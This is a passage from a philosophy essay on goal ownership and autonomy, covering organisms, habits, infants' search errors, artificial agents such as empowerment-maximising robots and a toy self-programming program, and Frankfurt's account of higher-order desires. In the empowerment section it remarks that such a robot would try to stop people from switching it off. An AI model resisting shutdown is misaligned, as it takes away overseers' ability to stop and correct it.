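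Hooker thinks agents solve "open problems" this way. In an open problem, such as how to stay safe or throw a good party, the agent starts without a clear goal or test of success. He compares the cheetah to a detective who is looking into a murder victim's lovers until a receipt leads her to his business creditors. She then needs to understand the victim's finances, a goal she didn't have that morning and couldn't have listed in advance.

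This account explains how a goal can arise without anyone installing it. Natural selection supplied the cub's hunger and its capacity to learn, but the nearness norm also depended on the cub's own speed, its prey and its failed hunts. *Self-directed Agents* (2001) allows that self-directed agents can sometimes construct new goals. However, it holds that an agent cannot modify its own reactive processes, although evolution or an outside designer may. The hospital robot's rule of recharging below 15 per cent is reactive in this sense.

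The account is less successful with final goals. Getting close to prey matters to the cheetah only as a means to eating, and Hooker holds that learned norms get their authority from how the organism regenerates itself. One of his own examples doesn't fit this well. A cheetah may suspend hunting to protect her cubs, which does nothing to replenish her body and may mean she misses a meal. Hooker could reply that the family is a larger self-maintaining unit, since he allows that some communities are autonomous, but the goal would then seem to belong to the family, as the salmon's goal belonged to its lineage.

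Arnellos, Spyrou and Darzentas (2009), in *Towards the naturalization of agency based on an interactivist account of autonomy*, allow more room for new goals. They distinguish process closure, which is much the same as organisational closure, from interaction closure. In interaction closure, the results of interacting with the environment help maintain the processes that produce the interaction. A cheetah's hunting has interaction closure because the meat feeds the muscles and brain that did the hunting.

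According to Arnellos and colleagues, a system with process closure alone has only reactive agency, because it can respond only to the aspects of its surroundings that its existing functions can detect. Active agency is open-ended. The agent's goals are mostly ill-defined, so it can revise them and develop new functions to serve new goals. As its norms become more abstract, the agent can less easily tell whether it has met them and has to rely on what it anticipates.

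Neither account treats the artificial agents of its time as autonomous. Arnellos and colleagues object to Maes calling a computational agent autonomous, and Hooker wrote that no robot was yet autonomous in the biological sense. Both accounts also tie new goals to the agent's maintenance. Arnellos and colleagues say that a new function contributes to the system's autonomy "in new ways", but this still does not explain the hunger striker's protest.

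### Habits that keep one another going

The protest is easier to explain if an agent can maintain something other than its body. Barandiaran and Rama develop this idea in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness* using sensorimotor schemes. A scheme is a reliable way of coordinating movement and sensation, such as reaching for a door handle, and it depends on the brain, the body and the surroundings. Using a scheme tends to strengthen whatever supports it, so a habit lasts by recurring. Barandiaran and Rama compare a habit to a river that carves its bed deeper, which then channels the water more strongly.

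On this view, an identity emerges only when many habits depend on one another. A single habit is not an agent, and "resembles more a parasite than a proper subject". A cellist's daily practice, for example, keeps her playing accurate, her accuracy keeps her in a quartet, and the quartet's rehearsals give her music to practise. If she stopped practising, she might lose her place, and with it much of her reason to practise. This web of habits can continue or break up, as a cell can, and what it needs to continue sets norms for her playing. A bad rehearsal can fail to meet these norms even though it has no effect on her metabolism.

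This self-maintenance in behaviour is called sensorimotor autonomy. The analogy with a cell is imperfect because a cell makes its own enzymes, but the cellist's habits didn't make her fingers or her cello. Barandiaran and Rama can point out that the connections in her brain strengthen and weaken with use, and that people select, arrange and often build the surroundings their habits require. The network of habits therefore produces some of the structures it depends on. They accept that it also depends on a living body, so sensorimotor autonomy adds to biological autonomy rather than replacing it.

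### Goals as constraints on the network

For Barandiaran and Rama, a goal is a second-order constraint that influences which schemes an agent uses and how it combines them, but is not itself one of the schemes in the network. Someone who wants a snack may walk to the fridge and grab one, but she could satisfy the same goal with quite different movements. Barandiaran and Rama describe the goal as an attractor, a state that a system tends towards from many starting points, as a ball rolls to the bottom of a valley.

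Barandiaran and Rama propose that goals are transient attractors, which form, guide behaviour for a time and then dissolve. If a goal were whatever state a system settled into, no agent could ever fail, and the primary goal of every living thing would be to die. Goals also lose their influence once the agent has satisfied them, whereas an ordinary attractor persists. Barandiaran and Rama suggest imagining a ball on an elastic blanket, where the ball's movement changes the slopes that guide it. The ball doesn't represent the agent, though, because the agent also helps shape the blanket. They don't attempt the mathematics, so the proposal is still some way from a model that could identify a goal in a recording of someone's behaviour.

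Goals also form a hierarchy. In their example, a guest at a party wants ginger ale in a particular highball glass. She needs both the drink and the glass, but any source of either will do:

drink as she likes it = ginger ale AND glass

ginger ale = fridge OR pantry OR shop OR café

A woman who wants ginger ale tries the pantry if the fridge is empty. Her goal of getting ginger ale fails only when she has tried every source without success. She then needs another way to achieve the goal the drink served, such as feeling at ease among friends. These goals form a hierarchy, with the maintenance of her whole sensorimotor organisation at the top. Barandiaran and Rama call the structure a "heterarchy" because real goals overlap and conflict more than they would in a simple hierarchy.

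Behaviour must meet three requirements to count as directed at a goal. The first is initiation, which means the goal must begin to shape the behaviour. If someone out walking finds a 50-euro note and bends down to pick it up, the bending is directed at getting the note, but finding it doesn't turn her earlier walk into a search for money.

The second requirement, modulatory execution, resembles Frankfurt's idea of guidance. The agent must be able to compensate for disturbances such as wind or loose stones, and change its strategy when something blocks its way. A missile can do much of this, so the third requirement, meaningful termination, has to distinguish agents from such machines.

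After a success, the agent must move on to something else that suits its other goals. After a failure, it may repeat the attempt, adjust it, try a different method or give up, but the failure must affect what it does next. Giving up has a lasting effect, such as frustration or relief, that changes its other goals. A robot that records "failed" and halts would not meet these requirements, nor would one that halts after a success merely because its instructions have run out.

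### Infants who search in the wrong place

Barandiaran and Rama test their account on the A-not-B error, which the psychologist Jean Piaget described in infants. An experimenter hides a toy at place A, and an infant of 8 to 12 months finds it there. After at least three such trials, the experimenter hides the toy at place B while the infant watches. A few seconds later, the infant searches at A again. The error is more likely after more trials at A and, up to a point, after a longer delay before the search. Older infants need a longer delay to make the error (about 5 seconds at 10 months, compared with 3 at 8 months). The classic error disappears at around 12 months.

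The psychologists Esther Thelen and Linda Smith held that the same processes produce both correct reaches and mistaken ones. Several results fit this view better than the idea that the infant simply believes the toy is still at A. Infants do much better if they may stand during the B trials instead of sitting, and they rarely make the mistake when the task requires only looking. In another experiment, infants moved to the opposite side of the table after the A trials. They kept reaching to their left, which now took them to B, and found the toy.

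In Barandiaran and Rama's analysis, the earlier searches leave a motor memory that pulls the infant towards A, while a short-term memory of seeing the toy hidden pulls it towards B. An infant may look towards B while crawling to A. The mistake is a failure to coordinate these patterns, and to coordinate a habit that tends to repeat itself with the goal of getting the toy. This explains how the infant can be wrong by its own standard rather than an observer's.

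The evidence for the three requirements is uneven. The case for initiation is straightforward, because an infant too young to reach either place can neither succeed nor fail. For execution, Barandiaran and Rama cite an experiment in which infants redirected their movements when the target moved. They found no A-not-B study with obstacles, so they relied on research with slopes and stairs.

As evidence for termination, Barandiaran and Rama cite the finding that infants look at other people more after searching in the wrong place, which suggests that the infants expected to find the toy. The error usually persists for 5 to 7 trials before infants correct it. The most useful evidence would be what an infant does immediately after finding nothing at A. If it then tried B, it would clearly still want the toy. Barandiaran and Rama found little published on this and report only that experimenters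 have sometimes seen infants try B. This is a significant gap because they consider termination perhaps the most critical requirement, but an experimenter could fill it by waiting a minute before starting the next trial.

Even if the infant meets all three requirements, they don't credit it with full intentional control of its search. Intentional agency, in their sense, requires being able to reorganise one's goals, for instance by committing to one or changing their priority.

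### When a habit's goal is the agent's own

These accounts suggest that a goal is a system's own when the system's activity formed it and now depends on it. The cellist's goal of playing a difficult quartet well meets both conditions, because she came to it through playing and much of what she does each week would be pointless without it. The delivery robot's destination meets neither, because somebody typed it in and nothing else the robot does would be affected if it never arrived.

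The hunger striker's protest can meet both conditions too. It may have grown out of years of campaigning, and her friendships and daily routines may depend on the cause. But if she dies, her sensorimotor organisation ends with her metabolism, so maintaining that organisation, in the sense of making it last, can't explain the protest. Barandiaran and Rama could reply that she is preserving its coherence, which she would lose sooner by giving in than by starving. That description is believable, but it weakens the analogy with a cell, which has to last to maintain itself.

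Of the two conditions, present dependence matters more than formation, which matters mainly as the usual way the dependence comes about. Bickhard holds that a system's history is relevant to how it came to exist but not to whether something serves a function in it now. Barandiaran and Rama also look to a system's present organisation, deliberately departing from theories that derive functions from past natural selection.

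Compulsions are a hard case for this view. Suppose a man checks his front door twenty times before he can leave for work. His own activity formed the habit, and each check strengthens it, yet he may regard it as an affliction. Barandiaran and Rama classify compulsive checking as blind repetition. He checks again although the door is locked and he has learned nothing new, so the behaviour has no goal for him to own.

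This reply overlooks the possibility that the man's goal has changed. They also describe someone who keeps swiping a bank card after it has failed, and suggest that her goal has changed from paying to finding out whether the card works. The man at the door may similarly be trying to end his doubt. If he also photographs the lock or asks a neighbour to look at it, he is trying different ways to reach the same goal, and his behaviour begins to meet all three requirements.

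Their better reply compares a single habit to a parasite. Checking maintains itself at the expense of his other habits, since it makes him late and strains his marriage. It is his in the sense that he does it, but the rest of his life doesn't depend on it. This reply works for many compulsions, but not when the rest of a person's life has come to depend on the habit. A heavy drinker's friendships, evenings and ways of coping with bad news may all depend on drinking. If he resolves one morning to stop, nothing yet depends on the resolution. The drinking is then his own by the test of dependence and the resolution hardly is, although he might well say the opposite.

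Barandiaran and Rama could answer that the resolution is an exercise of intentional agency, because he is trying to reorganise his goals. This answer seems promising, but it makes ownership depend on his capacity to take a stand on his habits, and they don't explain in any detail how a network of habits acquires that capacity.

Habits taught by a trainer raise a different problem, because both the trainer and the agent shape them. Suppose a trainer teaches a guide dog to stop at kerbs by giving it food whenever it does. The dog's activity formed the habit, since each stop made the next more likely, but the trainer decided which movements would earn food. For Bickhard, the trainer's part shouldn't matter, because stopping at kerbs serves a function for the dog if it now helps maintain the dog's way of getting about.

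The idea of self-directedness suggests a stricter test, which is whether the dog can evaluate and change the habit. A dog that stops at every kerb and sets off on every command has a reactive habit that only the trainer can alter. A dog that refuses to cross when a car is coming is at least adjusting its behaviour to the likely result. Trainers also teach guide dogs to do this, so the test shows that the dog now has some control over the habit, but not that the habit is free of the trainer's influence.

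The same reasoning applies to the woman who was manipulated into her ambition. After ten years, her training, her job and most of her friendships may depend on it, and it is reasonable to call the ambition hers even if it wasn't at first. Many people acquired their careers from their parents in much the same way. This is harder to accept if the manipulator also chose the job and introduced her to the friends, because he would then have arranged the dependence that is supposed to make the ambition her own.

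## Artificial agents built to form their own goals

The designer of an artificial agent is in much the same position as a manipulator who plants an ambition in someone and then arranges the life that comes to depend on it. The designer chooses the agent's body, its first motives, and often the world it learns in. Some researchers have tried to build agents whose designers decide less of this, so that the agent forms at least some goals that nobody gave it. Most of the results are small simulations, so it is fairly easy to list what the designer still supplied.

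### Motives that a designer adds

In *Enactive artificial intelligence*, Froese and Ziemke assess embodied AI, which gave up detailed internal models of the world in favour of robots that continuously sense and act in it. They agree that it produced more robust and flexible robots. But the field's usual design principles, which Rolf Pfeifer and colleagues collected, include a "value principle". Under this principle, the designer should give the robot its motivations, for instance as feedback about whether an action was good or bad. Froese and Ziemke object that these are not motivations for the robot itself.

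Froese and Ziemke discuss a robot of Parisi's that has two additional inputs, one for hunger and one for thirst. The inputs affect what the robot does, but Froese and Ziemke think that saying it drinks because it wants to is at best a metaphor. They think such inputs only complicate the rule that leads from its sensors to its motors. An engineer could relabel the thirst input "curiosity" and the robot would behave the same way.

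However, being able to relabel a robot's input without changing its behaviour doesn't show that the input isn't a motive. If an anatomist renamed the neurons that are active when a person is thirsty, the person would go on drinking as before, and her thirst would still be real. A label can't make an input a motive, but something else about the robot might, so Froese and Ziemke need to explain what the robot lacks. They answer with two design principles.

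The principle of constitutive autonomy requires a system to generate "its own systemic identity at some level of description". The principle of adaptivity requires it to actively regulate its interaction with the environment in relation to a viability constraint, a limit it must stay within. Froese and Ziemke hold that a system must satisfy both principles for anything to matter from its own perspective. They don't claim that the two are sufficient, and they concede that their account doesn't explain why there is something it is like to be a living thing.

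A designer can easily satisfy just the adaptivity principle, because the viability constraint can come from outside the agent. Paul Bourgine and John Stewart described a robot on a table that must keep moving without falling off the edge. Froese and Ziemke imagine adding the rule that it must also stay on one half of the table. Crossing the middle would count as a failure only for the experimenter, because it makes no difference to the robot. Froese and Ziemke still find such robots useful for studying how regulation works.

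The robot EcoBot-II comes closer to having a constraint of its own. Its microbial fuel cells turn unrefined biomass into power, so it has to keep its microbes fed to keep moving. Froese and Ziemke see something important in this mutual dependence, but they agree with the robot's builders that it is a symbiosis between a machine and living things. The microbes are the only part that would die if they went unfed. The builders supplied the rest of the robot, including its need for a stable supply of energy.

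The constitutive autonomy principle requires an agent to produce itself, so an engineer can't meet it by building the finished agent. Froese and Ziemke call this "the hard problem of enactive AI". The engineer must instead create conditions in which an agent forms and then produces the desired behaviour. Artificial evolution, in which a program repeatedly copies and varies the best-performing candidates, doesn't solve the problem, because it needs individuals to score and select, and a programmer has to specify at least roughly what those are.

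In *How (Not) to Model Autonomous Behaviour*, Di Paolo and Iizuka (2007) defend the same change in the designer's job. They argue that a system with "no say" in its own organisation can only follow its design, however flexibly it behaves, and its goals remain the designer's. An engineer can avoid this without contradiction by designing only the conditions under which an autonomous system constitutes itself.

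But a sufficiently knowledgeable engineer could choose the conditions that lead to exactly the agent she wants. Without ever touching the agent, she would have determined its goals as surely as if she had typed them in. If those goals are still the agent's own, it must be because the agent now sustains itself through its own activity. The requirement that the designer have no direct influence is therefore better understood as advice about how to build such an agent than as part of what makes its goals its own.

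### Robots with their sensors swapped

People who wear goggles that distort their vision are clumsy at first and eventually adapt. Natural selection is unlikely to have prepared anyone for this, so they probably adapt through some more general mechanism in how organisms work. The cybernetician W. Ross Ashby proposed one such mechanism, ultrastability. When a disturbance pushes a system's internal variables out of bounds, the system changes its own organisation until they return.

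Di Paolo, in *Homeostatic adaptation to inversion of the visual field and other sensorimotor disruptions*, built this idea into simulated robots, each controlled by a network of artificial neurons. Each robot had to drive to a series of lights, which appeared one at a time, each some distance from the last. When a neuron's firing rate left its acceptable range, a rule changed the strengths of the neuron's incoming connections until the rate returned to that range. Artificial evolution selected robots both for reaching the lights and for keeping their neurons' firing rates within range.

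Di Paolo then swapped the left and right light sensors. When a light was on a robot's left, the signal now arrived on the right, so the robot turned away from the light it had evolved to approach. In most cases this drove neurons out of their range, and their connections started to change. After a long period of failure, robots began driving towards the lights again. Froese and Ziemke say this happened in some of the evolved robots. Robots also adapted to drastic changes in the strength of their sensors and motors.

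The recovery is impressive because the evolution of Di Paolo's robots hadn't included a trial with swapped sensors. In a later model by Eduardo Izquierdo and Inman Harvey, by contrast, evolution had selected a simulated agent for its ability to learn whether food lay up or down a temperature gradient and to revise what it had learned when conditions changed. Nothing in Di Paolo's robots measured whether they were getting closer to a light, and the neurons responded only to their own activity. Reaching the lights and stable firing went together because evolution had selected for both.

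This connection could also fail because, as Froese and Ziemke point out, a network might get its firing rates back to normal without any suitable change in the robot's behaviour. Suppose a robot with swapped sensors starts turning on the spot, and this happens to keep every neuron within range. The robot then meets the standard for its neurons but not the one for finding lights. Di Paolo set both standards, so neither is more the robot's own than the other.

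The robots also never acquired a new goal. They lost the ability to reach lights and regained it, so the experiment concerns how an agent can repair its pursuit of an old goal. Di Paolo and Iizuka later described what the experiment leaves out by distinguishing coping, in which an agent is absorbed in pursuing something, from openness, in which it has no definite goal and small events easily affect it. For example, someone puts down what he is reading and looks idly round his desk. A car horn makes him glance out of the window, where he notices that the garden needs attention, and he goes out to work on it. He would probably have ignored the horn while he was absorbed in reading.

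Di Paolo and Iizuka observe that most robotics research concerns coping, and a smaller part concerns recovery when coping breaks down. They discuss two models that go further. In the first, an agent could issue instructions to itself, but they concluded from its fragility that a designer can't assign autonomy to a component as a function. In the second, an agent developed preferences between kinds of behaviour. The state of its neurons influenced its behaviour, its behaviour affected whether the neurons stayed within an acceptable range, and leaving that range could reorganise the network. The designer still supplied the range and the behaviours between which a preference could form. Di Paolo and Iizuka present both models as aids to thinking about autonomy and don't claim that either agent is autonomous.

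### Keeping one's options open

Another approach is to give the agent a single general preference that isn't tied to any particular task. One candidate is empowerment, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005. It measures how much an agent's actions could influence what the agent later senses. An agent that maximises empowerment moves to states where different actions would have noticeably different effects, whether or not it then performs them.

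Formally, empowerment is the greatest amount of information that the agent's actions can carry to its later sensor states. If Aₜ is the action at time t and Sₜ₊₁ is what the sensors register one step later, the empowerment of the present state is

max over p(a) of [H(Sₜ₊₁) − H(Sₜ₊₁ | Aₜ)],

where H is entropy and p(a) is the probability of choosing each action. The first entropy is high when many sensor readings could follow. The second is low when the action determines which of them does. If every action has a definite result, empowerment is simply log₂ n, where n is the number of results that the sensors can tell apart.

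Suppose an agent on a grid can move north, south, east or west, or stay where it is, and can sense which square it is on. In the open, the five actions lead to five different squares, so its empowerment is log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. In a corner, walls block two of the moves. Those moves leave the agent where it was, as staying does, so only three results are possible and its empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. An agent that maximised empowerment would leave the corner.

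The corner also shows why the formula takes a maximum. An agent that chose its five actions equally often would stay in the corner three times out of five, and its actions would carry only about 1.37 bits. To reach the maximum of 1.58 bits, it has to make the three results equally likely. The maximum describes what the agent could do with its actions and is not a rule for how often to perform them.

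Guckelsberger and Salge, in *Does Empowerment Maximisation Allow for Enactive Artificial Agents?*, consider whether empowerment could be the intrinsic value that Froese and Ziemke require. They admit that it isn't "truly emergent", since a designer may write it into the agent. But they judge it "sufficiently intrinsic" because an agent can calculate it from its own actions and sensors, the calculation is the same for any body, and it doesn't depend on an external reward or on what the sensor readings mean.

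Guckelsberger and Salge also connect empowerment with survival. A robot's empowerment falls to zero when it loses all influence over what it senses. Empowerment therefore indicates whether the robot can still do anything, which its energy level doesn't, since a robot with a full battery can be switched off. A robot that maintained its empowerment would try to stop people from switching it off. Guckelsberger and Salge add that keeping empowerment above zero preserves the capacity to keep it above zero. They compare this circularity to autopoiesis and conclude that such a system has organisational closure.

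That conclusion is too strong. A delivery robot could keep its empowerment high for years without producing any of its own parts, if technicians replaced the worn ones. Zero empowerment isn't a reliable sign of death either, although Guckelsberger and Salge treat it as the point from which an agent can't recover unaided. Someone who faints is briefly unable to act or sense, but she recovers unaided because her body keeps maintaining itself without any action on her part.

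They claim, more carefully, that maximising empowerment can't give an agent a precarious existence but can help it maintain one it already has. In a simulation by Guckelsberger and Polani, agents that maximised empowerment survived even when energy was very scarce. Within such an agent, they argue, empowerment would give features of the world genuine relevance, at least if Froese and Ziemke are right about what relevance requires. On this view, the goal is the agent's own mainly because the agent's existence is precarious, and empowerment gives it a way to tell better situations from worse ones.

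Guckelsberger and Salge question whether adaptivity is strictly necessary. They argue that an agent can have stronger or weaker reasons to move even if it is always either intact or destroyed, with no damage in between. Their example is such an agent crossing a narrow bridge in the wind. It can still distinguish the middle of the bridge from the edge, because a gust at the edge is more likely to end its capacity to act.

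Although empowerment is general, the designer still strongly influences what the agent will seek by choosing its sensors, its actions and the number of steps it looks ahead. Suppose the agent on the grid can sense only whether it is touching a wall. In the middle of a large grid, none of its actions changes that reading, so its empowerment is zero. On a square along one side, moving away from the wall changes the reading and staying doesn't, so its empowerment is 1 bit. The agent that preferred open space now prefers to be beside a wall, although its rule is the same.

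A delivery robot that maximised empowerment might wait beside the lifts, where it has the most places to go, and never deliver a box. That goal would not be the hospital's, but a goal can fail to serve anyone else without belonging to the agent. Many goals that are plainly a person's own also reduce her options, as when a hunger striker gives up nearly all of hers. Guckelsberger and Salge partly allow for this, since they say that a preference for open options guides an agent when it has no more specific goals, but they don't explain how it would acquire those goals.

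### Whether expected states leave room for new goals

Another general preference, drawn from the free energy principle, is to stay in expected states. Kiverstein and colleagues argue that active inference, the theory of action based on this principle, could give enactive theorists the formal models of autonomy and adaptivity that they lack. In an artificial agent of this kind, the expected states serve as goals. A modeller must either specify them or supply the process by which the agent acquires them.

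Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer, in *Laying down a forking path*, think that the mathematics conflicts with the enactive view more fundamentally. The principle applies to systems that settle into a steady state, where the probability of finding the system in any given condition no longer changes. But over a living agent's history, the relevant variables, and even the laws relating them, can change. A caterpillar that becomes a butterfly doesn't return to a range of conditions it occupied before, and neither does a person who takes up the cello and, years later, organises her week around a quartet.

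Kiverstein and colleagues reply that an agent may keep forming and dissolving patterns of activity without settling into any of them. It could then revisit certain states on average and still be changed by its history. But the models that would show this don't exist yet. Di Paolo and colleagues don't claim to have proved it impossible, and they accept that the principle may be useful for analysing particular data. Until someone builds the models, active inference explains more clearly how an agent pursues the states it expects than how it comes to have a new goal.

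### Programs made from remembered interactions

Georgeon and Riegler (2019) argue in *CASH only* that a computational system can gain constitutive autonomy by "motorsensory self-programming". The system learns patterns of interaction from experience and can then simulate them internally or enact them in the environment. Each learned pattern is a new computational process, so the system in effect adds to its own program.

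The mechanism's name reverses the more usual "sensorimotor", which suits a cycle that begins with an action and ends with what the agent senses as a result. An interaction here means an action together with its result, so pressing a button and seeing a lamp flash is a different interaction from pressing the same button and seeing nothing.

The toy program described here was written to illustrate the mechanism and is not Georgeon and Riegler's published algorithm. It can press button A or button B. A lamp flashes whenever the program presses a different button from the one it pressed just before, so the first press never produces a flash. The programmer has given each interaction a fixed number, its valence, which is +1 if the lamp flashes and −1 if it stays dark. The program is therefore rewarded for alternating the buttons.

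```
memory = empty
units  = none

repeat:
  CHOOSE  Look up what has followed the last interaction before.
          If any of it had a positive valence, choose the best.
          Otherwise choose A, or B if A has already failed here.
          If a stored unit begins with the chosen button,
          choose the whole unit.

In the enact step, the agent presses the button, or each button in the unit in turn, and checks the lamp after every press. If the lamp does something unexpected, the agent abandons the unit.

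  RECORD  For every press, add 1 to the count for the pair
          (previous interaction, this interaction).

  REUSE   If a pair has occurred twice and its valences
          add up to more than 0, store it as a unit.
```

A+ means pressing A and getting a flash, and A− means pressing A and getting none. B+ and B− work the same way. The program's first nine choices are as follows.

| Choice | Last interaction | What memory contains about it | Enacted | Valence |
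|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | nothing | A− | −1 |
| 2 | A− | nothing | A− | −1 |
| 3 | A− | A failed | B+ | +1 |
| 4 | B+ | nothing | A+ | +1 |
| 5 | A+ | nothing | A− | −1 |
| 6 | A− | A failed, B worked | B+ | +1 |
| 7 | B+ | A worked | A+ | +1 |
| 8 | A+ | A failed | B+, A+ | +2 |
| 9 | A+ | A failed, B worked | B+, A+ | +2 |

The program makes its last mistake at the fifth choice. It has never had to act after A+ before, so it falls back on pressing A. By the end of the sixth choice, the pair A−, B+ has occurred twice, but its valences cancel out, so the program doesn't store it. At the seventh choice, the pair B+, A+ occurs for the second time. Its valences add up to 2, so the program stores it as a unit. From the eighth choice on, the program chooses this unit and presses two buttons with each choice.

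In this world the unit only saves the program a decision, because the program would have pressed the same buttons anyway. Units matter more if the lamp flashes only when a press repeats the last button and differs from the one before that. Pressing A, A, B, B, A, A and so on keeps the lamp flashing. After the program has pressed A twice and got a flash, the lamp will stay dark on the next press whichever button it chooses, so a program that looks one press ahead has no reason to prefer either. If it looks two presses ahead, it can compare pairs of presses. B followed by B has a total valence of 0, and every other pair has a total of −2.

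A program that had stored these pairs could compare their totals before pressing anything. This is a very simple case of what Georgeon and Riegler call simulating a pattern internally. A fuller version of the program could also record which units follow which and combine them into longer ones. After storing the unit B, A, it might store B, A, B, A, and later use that as part of an even longer unit.

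Georgeon and Riegler also claim that self-programming changes how the environment appears from the viewpoint of the mechanism that selects behaviour. In the toy world, that mechanism can at first choose only to press A or to press B. By the eighth choice, it can also choose to press B and then A, with two flashes as the expected result. The options changed because of what this program happened to do, while the buttons and the lamp stayed the same.

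This is an advance on a stored destination, because no line of the program specifies alternating. If the lamp flashed when a button was repeated, the same program would soon settle on pressing A over and over. A programmer who didn't know which world the program would enter couldn't predict which habit it would form.

It is less clear that the result counts as constitutive autonomy. Georgeon and Riegler define this as a system's capacity to keep developing its own constitution and its coupling with the environment. For Froese and Ziemke, a constitutively autonomous system must also generate its own identity, and its existence is precarious. The button-pressing program acquires new parts but does nothing to keep itself going. If someone stops it for a year and restarts it from the same memory, it continues from where it was. Georgeon and Riegler say only that constitutive autonomy in computational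 systems "could lead to genuine agency".

### The effect of preset valences

Suppose the programmer swaps the two valences, so that a dark lamp counts as +1 and a flash as −1. The first two presses of A leave the lamp dark, which is now a good result. The program learns that A works after A−, so it keeps pressing A forever without producing a flash. The learning rules and the world are the same as before, but changing two numbers has produced the opposite habit.

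Preset valences therefore reintroduce the designer's goals, to an extent that depends on what she knew. If she had studied the toy world and wanted the program to alternate, the valences were an indirect way of getting it to do so, much as a trainer gets a guide dog to stop at kerbs. If she knew nothing about the world, she supplied only a preference for flashes, and the program worked out how to get them. In both cases, alternating is a means of getting flashes, and the preference for flashes that the designer built in is the nearest thing the program has to a final goal.

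Removing the valences wouldn't solve the problem, because a mechanism that selects between patterns needs some basis for selecting. If the program chose whatever had most often followed its last interaction, it would press A forever, because A followed by A is the first pair it records. Its designer would have replaced a preference for flashes with a preference for the familiar. The designer could also have used empowerment. Each of these is an installed motive, and installed motives raise the same regress however general they are.

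Giving the program a use for the flashes also wouldn't settle whether its goals are its own. An engineer could connect the lamp to a charger so that every flash helped charge the battery, but a flat battery would only interrupt the program, as it does the delivery robot.

A more promising change would be to let the habits maintain themselves. Kiverstein and colleagues explain that engineers have found it hard to build robots that physically produce themselves, so some have tried to build robots whose patterns of behaviour sustain themselves. In *Robotics Inspired in the Organism*, Di Paolo (2010) asks whether a habit could count as an autonomous identity beyond the organism.

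The toy program could move a little way in this direction if it gradually forgot any unit it didn't use. The short unit B, A would then last only as long as the program kept enacting it, either alone or as part of the longer B, A, B, A. The longer unit couldn't exist without the shorter one, and using the longer one would keep the shorter one in memory. Suppose also that the program came to choose the strongest unit, whatever its valence, and no longer abandoned a unit when the lamp did something unexpected. It would then keep alternating after someone disconnected the lamp, because alternating was the pattern it had practised most.

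The programmer would still have chosen the rate of forgetting, but that wouldn't determine which habits survived. But a program that presses two buttons in turn beside a dead lamp looks more like the man who can't stop checking his door than like an agent with a goal of its own. The man can regard his checking as an affliction and try to stop, while the program could lose its habit through disuse but can't reject it.

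## Making goals one's own by reflection and self-given principles

The man who keeps checking his front door can wish he had no urge to check it. Many philosophers base goal ownership on this ability to favor some of one's own motives over others. On their accounts, a goal belongs to a person if she endorses it, meaning she has considered it and accepts it as one to act on. She need not have chosen it, and it need not help keep her alive. The accounts differ on what endorsement is. For Harry Frankfurt, it begins with a desire about one's own desires. For Christine Korsgaard, it is a decision to act on a principle, and a person becomes an agent by making such decisions.

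### Three addicts

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Frankfurt distinguished first-order from second-order desires. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take a drug. A second-order desire is a desire to have or not to have a certain first-order desire. A person has a second-order volition when she wants a particular desire to be the one that moves her to act.

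Frankfurt illustrates the difference with a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel their craving to understand them better, but doesn't want the craving to make him take the drug. The doctor therefore has a second-order desire without a second-order volition.

Frankfurt then describes three addicts whose cravings are equally irresistible. The unwilling addict also wants to stay off the drug, and that is the desire he wants to act on. When he takes the drug anyway, he can reasonably say that the craving moved him against his will, because he had sided with the other desire and so made it more truly his own. The willing addict is delighted with his addiction and would try to restore the craving if it weakened. He couldn't have refrained from taking the drug, but the desire that moves him is his own. The last addict doesn't care which of his desires moves him. Frankfurt calls him a wanton,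 as he does very young children and all nonhuman animals.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) classes this theory as "coherentist", meaning it holds that an agent governs herself when her motive is in harmony with whatever mental state represents her point of view. In the strict version, it doesn't matter how she came to have that state or whether it is well informed.

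Frankfurt's theory handles the heavy drinker better than the test of dependence did. If he wants his resolution to stop drinking to be what moves him, that resolution is already his own, even though nothing in his life depends on it yet, and the drinking is something he opposes. If he had no objection to his drinking, the drinking would be his own.

### Why the higher desire should speak for the person

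Gary Watson raised the standard objection in *Free Agency* (1975). A second-order volition is only another desire, so adding one to a conflict adds a competing desire without showing that any of them represents the person. If the second-order volition needs support from a third-order one, the third will need a fourth, and so on. If it needs no support, it is unclear why the first-order desire needed any.

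The objection is easier to see in a machine. Suppose an engineer gives the hospital delivery robot a module that ranks its motive to deliver above its motive to recharge. Because of a bug, the motive to recharge keeps prevailing, and the robot goes to the charger when its ranking favours making a delivery to the fourth floor. Its motives now have roughly the same structure as the unwilling addict's, but nobody would conclude that the robot recharges against its will. The ranking is just one more installed setting, and so would be a further module that ranked the rankings.

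Frankfurt's first reply was that a person can identify with a desire decisively, which settles the question at every higher level at once. In *Identification and Wholeheartedness* (1987), he compared this to checking arithmetic. Someone who has added up a column of figures can check the answer, and then check the check. It isn't arbitrary for her to stop once she is confident that further checking would give the same result. Similarly, a person can stop asking which desire to side with when she has no reservations left.

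This still left unclear what it means to have no reservations. If it meant having a further attitude of approval, the regress would start again. Frankfurt therefore proposed in *The Faintest Passion* (1992) that a person is wholehearted when she is satisfied with her desire, and that satisfaction is just the absence of any inclination to change her state of mind.

That stops the regress, but Michael Bratman objected that someone may have no inclination to change because he is depressed or exhausted. Frankfurt had partly anticipated this by requiring that the satisfaction come from the person's understanding of her own condition. This sensible requirement also excludes the delivery robot, which has no inclination to change but doesn't understand its condition. However, Frankfurt's account now depends mostly on this understanding, and he says much less about it than about desires.

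Other philosophers look for a state of mind that better represents the person. For Watson, it is the person's judgement of what is worth doing, and for Bratman, it is her longer-term plans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes theories on which endorsement has authority only because the person's reasoning supports it, so she must be able to change her mind when she finds good reason to. These theories explain why endorsement is more than a strong feeling about a feeling, but they assume that there is already a person who judges, plans or reasons. Korsgaard tries to explain how such a person comes to exist.

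### How a decision makes an agent

Korsgaard (1999), in *Self-Constitution in the Ethics of Plato and Kant*, begins by rejecting the "Combat Model", on which reason and passion are two forces fighting for control of a person. If the stronger force simply determines her behaviour, it is hard to see how an action differs from a blush or a twitch. If she herself chooses between reason and passion, she is apparently something other than both, and it is unclear what she is or what principle she could use to choose.

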